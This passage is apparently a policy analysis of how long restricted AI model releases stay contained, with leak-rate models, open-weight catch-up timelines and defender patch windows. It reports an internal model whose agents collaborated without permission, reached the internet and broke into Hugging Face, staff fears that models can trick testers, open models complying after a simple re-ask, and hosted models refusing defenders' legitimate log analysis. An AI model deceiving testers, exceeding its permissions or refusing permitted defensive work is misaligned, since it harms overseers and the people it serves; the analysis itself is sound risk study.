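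The levels are based on expert judgement, not on measurements of how often each kind of attacker succeeds. They also concern the theft of weights. Even if a developer protected its weights extremely well, an outsider could still use the model through a contractor's account, so the Mythos Preview incident is little evidence of which level Anthropic had reached.

A state is more patient than a hobbyist, as well as more skilled. It can pay an employee for years before asking for anything, and it has no reason to post stolen weights on 4chan. The developer might therefore never see a marked copy, have anything to take down, or learn whom to sue. If the state only uses a hosted model, the developer can close the account once it finds it. But a state's agent who asks the same questions as a legitimate security researcher could keep that account for a long time.

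## How long can a restricted AI release stay contained, and is the delay worth having?

A developer that restricts a famous AI model can expect the public to know about it almost at once, and someone outside the approved group to use it within months. The developer can probably keep the weights from becoming public for years, but that may not help much, because another developer is likely to publish the weights of a similar model within a year.

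The estimates below are for a leading hosted model with hundreds of partner organisations. They are judgements from a small and biased record.

| What gets out | Likely time after the restricted release starts | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Already out, or out within days | High |
| Use by at least one outsider | A day to six months | Low to moderate |
| A public copy of the weights | More than three years if only the developer and its cloud partners hold them; a week to four months if many outsiders receive copies | Moderate |
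| A copy that a state steals and keeps secret | Unknown | None |
| A rival's equivalent, with safeguards | Two weeks to six months | Moderate |
| An equivalent with public weights | Five to nine months | Moderate |

The first estimate is the safest, since developers usually announce a restricted release themselves. The second depends heavily on how many people have access.

### A simple model of leaks

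Suppose that *N* people have access to a model and each has the same small chance of leaking it, at a yearly rate *r*. One person keeps quiet for *t* years with probability exp(−*r*·*t*). If they all act independently, these probabilities multiply, so the chance of at least one leak by time *t* is

1 − exp(−N·r·t)

This reaches 50% after about 0.69 ÷ (N × r) years. If *r* is 1% a year (an invented value), a secret shared by 1,000 people has an even chance of leaking within about 25 days. With 50 people, the chance reaches even after about 17 months.

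Nobody has measured *r* for AI models. The physicist David Robert Grimes tried to measure it for conspiracies in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). He used three secrets that eventually came out: mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, a scandal over unreliable forensic evidence at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated. From the number of people involved and the years each secret lasted, he estimated a rate of about four leaks per million people per year. At that rate, a secret shared by about 2,500 people would have a 95% chance of lasting five years. A faked Moon landing, which would have involved hundreds of thousands of people, would probably have come out within four years.

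Critics found several problems. In some of the original paper's curves, the chance that a secret had already come out fell over time, which is impossible, and the journal published a correction. All three secrets had also been exposed, so the data left out any that people are still keeping, which makes the estimated rate too high. But Grimes counted the agency's whole staff as sharing the surveillance secret, although many of them probably knew nothing about it, which makes the rate too low.

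Even a perfect estimate of how often conspiracies leak would be little help in predicting AI leaks. Someone who lets a friend try a chatbot probably thinks it is harmless, whereas a person who exposes a crime they took part in may go to prison. At Grimes's rate, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a model to themselves for about 170 years, compared with 25 days in the invented example.

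Mythos Preview fits the formula badly. If its first 50 or so partner organisations gave access to 2,000 people, *r* would have to be about 13% for a leak on the first day to be as likely as not. That means roughly one person in eight would leak access every year. It is much more likely that the risk changed over time. Hunters already knew the model's name and tried to reach it as soon as Anthropic announced it, and the group that succeeded reportedly already had access to other Anthropic models.

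The people with access are not independent either. If 1,000 contractors are split evenly among 20 vendors, a fault in one vendor's system can expose 50 accounts at once. The formula also leaves out break-ins like the one at NovelAI, which are the risk most likely to involve a state.

### What can a clean record prove?

A run of cases without a leak is reassuring only if it is long. If the true chance of a leak is *p* in each case, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest value of *p* that the record still allows at 95% confidence, which is about

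3 ÷ n

Twenty releases without a leak are compatible with a true risk of up to 15% per release. That figure comes from an approximation that overstates the risk when there are few releases. Five of the restricted releases in 2026 had no reported breach or alleged resale. Even if they were independent, the exact calculation would still allow a risk of up to 45% per release.

Unreported leaks weaken the bound. If the public hears about only a third of breaches, a run of 20 releases with no reported leak is consistent with a true risk as high as about 42%.

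The record for closed weights is longer. By December 2026, OpenAI had kept the weights of its leading models private for about six and a half years, and Anthropic and Google for between three and four years each. That is roughly 14 company-years without a confirmed public leak, so the yearly rate could be as high as 3 ÷ 14, or 21%. At that rate, a company would have an even chance of keeping its weights off the internet for more than three years, which is the estimate in the table. The estimate covers only copies that become public. The past may also be a poor guide, because the models are now worth far more to a thief than GPT-3 was in 2020.

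### How far behind are the equivalents?

A model with public weights that matches the restricted one matters most for security, because nobody can withdraw it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) calls the time before such a model arrives a preparation period for defenders. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated the length of that period in July 2026.

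AISI gave the models 70 short security tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai published in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also ran longer tests on "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model has to attack step by step. On these, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. It treated the cyber range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges.

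Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also matched the model's security skills with those of Opus 4.6. Gordon's *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek put itself three to six months behind the best models. Older estimates of the gap in general ability are a little longer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave four to eight months, and Zhang's *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites six months to a year.

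A few months is a large gap at the current pace. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks the best models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. A model four to seven months behind this trend can complete tasks about a third to just over half as long as those the best models can complete.

### When did other models match Mythos Preview?

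OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to Claude Mythos within weeks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that it was the second model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* treated the two models as equals.

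The comparison involved an early version of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger version, which was about seven months ahead of the trend in security skills. GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in three. That difference alone is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is better, because two equally good models given ten attempts each would show a gap this large about a quarter of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range that no model had finished before.

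The first claim that an open-weight model had caught up came soon afterwards, on 1 July, when Sivesind (2026) reported in *Alert* that GLM-5.2 was in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding software flaws. Some sceptics had never thought Mythos was far ahead. The security company AISLE found that cheap open models could identify flaws that Mythos had discovered. However, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* points out that AISLE told those models which parts of the code to examine and described the flaw to look for, which makes the task much easier.

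Finding a flaw is also only the first step in an attack. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the best closed models produced attacks that could run any code the attacker chose for about 20 of 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 produced none. It did complete The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, and AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. The test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

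Z.ai narrowed the gap further in August with GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that it scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws and confirming that they are real, against 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5. It scored lower than Mythos 5 at turning known flaws into working attacks, with 54.4% against 78.0%. In a six-hour test, it built 130 attacks and Mythos 5 built 247.

Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks because it was worried about these abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Security partners tested the model during the delay, and Z.ai then published the weights under a licence with few restrictions (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). In September, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3 had hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos and criticised its safeguards as weak (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class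 hacking abilities*). Anthropic competes with Z.ai and favours controls on dangerous models, but it was also admitting that its own lead had shrunk.

Moonshot closed most of the remaining gap in the autumn. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the two models performed about equally on three new ranges with stronger defences, and that neither could finish the hardest. AISI called Kimi K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach this level.

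Moonshot therefore published a comparable model about five months after Mythos 5 and seven months after Mythos Preview. The earlier estimates put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend and open models four to seven months behind the trend, which implied that an open equivalent would take 11 to 14 months. That calculation is rough because Epoch AI and AISI used different tests, but the gap is a reason not to assume that a big jump in ability brings an equally big delay.

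### Which clock ran out first?

| Event in 2026 | Date | Time since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders reportedly use Mythos Preview | 7 April | Less than a day |
| OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 with safeguards | Late April | A little over two weeks |
| Anthropic releases Fable 5 with safeguards | 9 June | 9 weeks |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2, which is similar at finding flaws | Mid-June | About 10 weeks |
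| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3, which sometimes completes The Last Ones | 27 July | 16 weeks |
| Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3, level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws | About the end of August | About 20 weeks |
| Moonshot publishes Kimi K3.1 Pro, comparable to Mythos 5 on the new ranges | November | About 7 months |

The leak came first, followed by a rival model, GPT-5.5, and then Anthropic's own wider release, Fable 5. The leak probably mattered least to defenders, because it gave access to only a handful of people, who reportedly built websites with it. The two later releases reached vastly more people, but with safeguards that an attacker had to get past.

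The open models ended the head start more thoroughly because their safeguards offer little protection. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, AISI could usually get it to comply just by asking again. The open models also cost less to run. AISI estimated that one long attempt on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

Hardware still keeps some attackers out. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, according to Commey, so a teenager with a gaming PC can download the model but not run it. GLM-5.3 is far smaller, at 320 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, it would need about 160 gigabytes of memory, which a criminal group could easily rent.

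### Did defenders have enough time?

Commey also calculates the chance that defenders finish their repairs before attackers have a similar tool, by assuming that both the repairs and the attackers' substitute arrive at random, at a constant average rate. If the developer plans no public release, the formula reduces to

chance of success = attackers' average time ÷ (attackers' average time + defenders' average time)

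The following values use AISI's four to seven months as a stand-in for the attackers' time.

| Average time to finish repairs | Substitute after 4 months on average | Substitute after 7 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 80% | 88% |
| 3 months | 57% | 70% |
| 6 months | 40% | 54% |

A planned public release lowers these figures. If the developer released the model without safeguards after nine weeks, the 70% in the table would fall to 44%. A long restriction does not guarantee success. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers three months, so a one-year restriction succeeds only 11% of the time, and a permanent one would hardly improve those odds.

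The calculation treats the whole defence as one job, but every organisation has its own software to repair, and attackers can target the slowest organisation. The open-weight gap is also an imperfect measure of how long attackers need to get and use a comparable model. A state might steal a model or buy access before a public equivalent appears, while a small gang might need months to learn to use the public one well.

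To repair a software flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a patch and test it, and then everyone who uses the software has to install the patch. Mozilla can send a new version of Firefox to most users within days, but a hospital may have to wait until it can safely switch off a machine. AI has greatly sped up the discovery of flaws and can also write patches, but users still have to install them.

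Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives an idea of what the industry considers reasonable. It normally allows software makers 90 days to fix a flaw. If they do, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details, so that people can install the patch. A flaw reported on 7 April could therefore have stayed private until 5 August, nine days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights.

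Once a patch is published, users also have to install it before attackers work out an attack by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, argued that Mythos had reduced the time available for patching from days to a few hours. Schappert cited no measurements for this and gave the wrong month for the group's access, but it is plausible that the time has shrunk, because a tool that builds attacks faster leaves people less time to install a patch.

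The evidence on how well defenders used their time is mixed. Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, but that figure doesn't show how many had been repaired. In July the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the organisations that need to fix them. According to Commey, the announcement included no figures on how quickly those organisations fixed them.

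In late October, software makers and researchers disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, saw this as the moment AI's security risks began to materialise. Lambert thought the strain on emergency responders looked like the system working, because it meant more people were trying to repair the internet. The disclosures came more than six months after Anthropic gave its partners Mythos Preview. Their number alone doesn't show whether the partners had left many flaws for others to find or whether some of the disclosures were a late result of the partners' work.

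### Whom does the restriction delay?

Restricting a model also keeps it from honest people. A well-funded attacker may find another way to get something similar, while a volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program probably can't. If so, the restriction delays the volunteer longer than it delays the attacker.

Commey built a welfare model to weigh this objection. It compares four policies: permanent restriction, early access for chosen defenders followed by a public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with almost none. In the model, defenders and sophisticated attackers look for substitutes if they are shut out, while opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The model adds up each policy's benefits over time and subtracts the harm, discounting later effects. It then subtracts a one-time loss for irreversible effects, such as the spread of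 copied weights.

The first result confirms the objection when sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. Then, and only then, restriction gives attackers more time with the ability. In Commey's main example, attackers need just over a year on average to find a substitute, and defenders need about 17 months. After a year of restriction, an attacker has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute, and a defender has a 50% chance. If both groups found the model equally useful, an immediate release would therefore increase defenders' abilities more than attackers'.

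But opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes for the model, so a release gives them nearly its full benefit. Someone who could never have written an attack might be able to with the model's help. Restriction holds this group back more than any other, and safeguards that an expert can remove may still stop many of them.

With the main example's values, the best policy is a defender-first period of about 20 months. Open weights with safeguards are a close second, permanent restriction is third and nearly unguarded weights are last. Commey then tested 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards were best in 43.6% of them, a defender-first period in 31.3%, permanent restriction in 18.3% and nearly unguarded weights in 6.8%.

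Commey chose the ranges of values rather than measuring them, so these percentages are not probabilities that a policy is right. Permanent restriction was best in 7.7% of combinations with narrow ranges but 32.3% with wide ones. The model also assumes that actors succeed independently, although a single leak could supply many attackers at once. It is mainly useful for showing which facts would decide the argument. Most of those facts, including how fast each group finds substitutes, have not been measured.

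A case from July 2026 supports the objection. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's security team wanted AI to help analyse more than 17,000 records of its actions. Commercial hosted models refused because the records contained real attack commands, so the team completed the analysis with GLM-5.2 on its own computers, which also kept the records private.

This was a failure of safeguards rather than of restricted access, and verifying defenders in advance might have prevented it. Commey also warns that we cannot infer from one incident how often such refusals happen. Still, the defenders lost time because a developer's system could not distinguish them from attackers. Tse and colleagues list this kind of use as a benefit of open weights, since defenders can adapt a model and run it without depending on a few providers.

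Restricting a model can also strengthen its substitutes. After a US government order in June cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Z.ai promoted GLM-5.2 as a model that nobody could withdraw, and Z.ai's shares rose more than 30% in a day, according to Gordon. The analysts Gordon interviewed expected companies and governments outside the United States to look more seriously at open models. More customers would give the makers of those models more money to catch up.

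A developer's decision about how long to restrict a model is not good evidence of what would be best for everyone, because the developer has its own interests. Restricting access can protect its revenue and make customers depend on it, even after the security benefit has gone. Publishing the weights can make the developer popular while other people are harmed by the misuse.

### Should the strongest models stay inside the company?

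*Frontier AI employees alarmed* (Morales, 2026) covered a report that, in November 2026, some staff at leading developers thought unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models were too powerful to release. They feared that executives did not grasp the risks and would put profit first. Researchers were still looking for ways to control the models, and one source said the models could trick human testers.

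Keeping a model internal removes some of the ways outsiders could reach it. Customers have no accounts for their employees to share, and the developer doesn't need to place copies with cloud partners. Rivals also can't collect the model's answers to train their own, which may delay an equivalent model. But the company's own staff still need access, and a spy or thief would have even more reason to want the weights. The news reports also show that outsiders already knew about the models.

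Internal-only use gives defenders less of a head start than a restricted release. In Commey's formula, the chance of success is zero if no defender can use the model. The developer could search for flaws itself and report them to the people who can fix them. This would work well for public code, but a bank might not want to hand over its private code. If a rival releases a similar model a few weeks later, everyone except the first developer will have lost that time to prepare.

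The argument for keeping a model internal is stronger if the danger comes from the model itself. A model that deceives its testers could cause harm even when well-meaning partners use it, so giving it to more defenders would not make it safer. Extra testing would then be worthwhile even if a rival caught up, because the developer would still learn whether its own model was safe to use.

Yet an internal model can cause harm outside the company before anyone releases it. OpenAI investigated the break-in at Hugging Face and traced it mainly to IM1, an internal research model it was testing with reduced safeguards. According to Commey, the investigation described agents that collaborated without permission and reached the internet. No outsider needed access to the model for this to happen. Staff who want to keep the strongest models internal therefore also need to ask what those models can reach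 from inside the company.

Commey recommends that developers decide in advance what would make them reconsider a restriction, such as new foreign model weights or a failure to deliver promised patches. Developers could do the same for an internal model. If a rival published an equivalent, the developer would have less reason to withhold its own model from defenders, but it would still have to fix anything that made the model unsafe to use.
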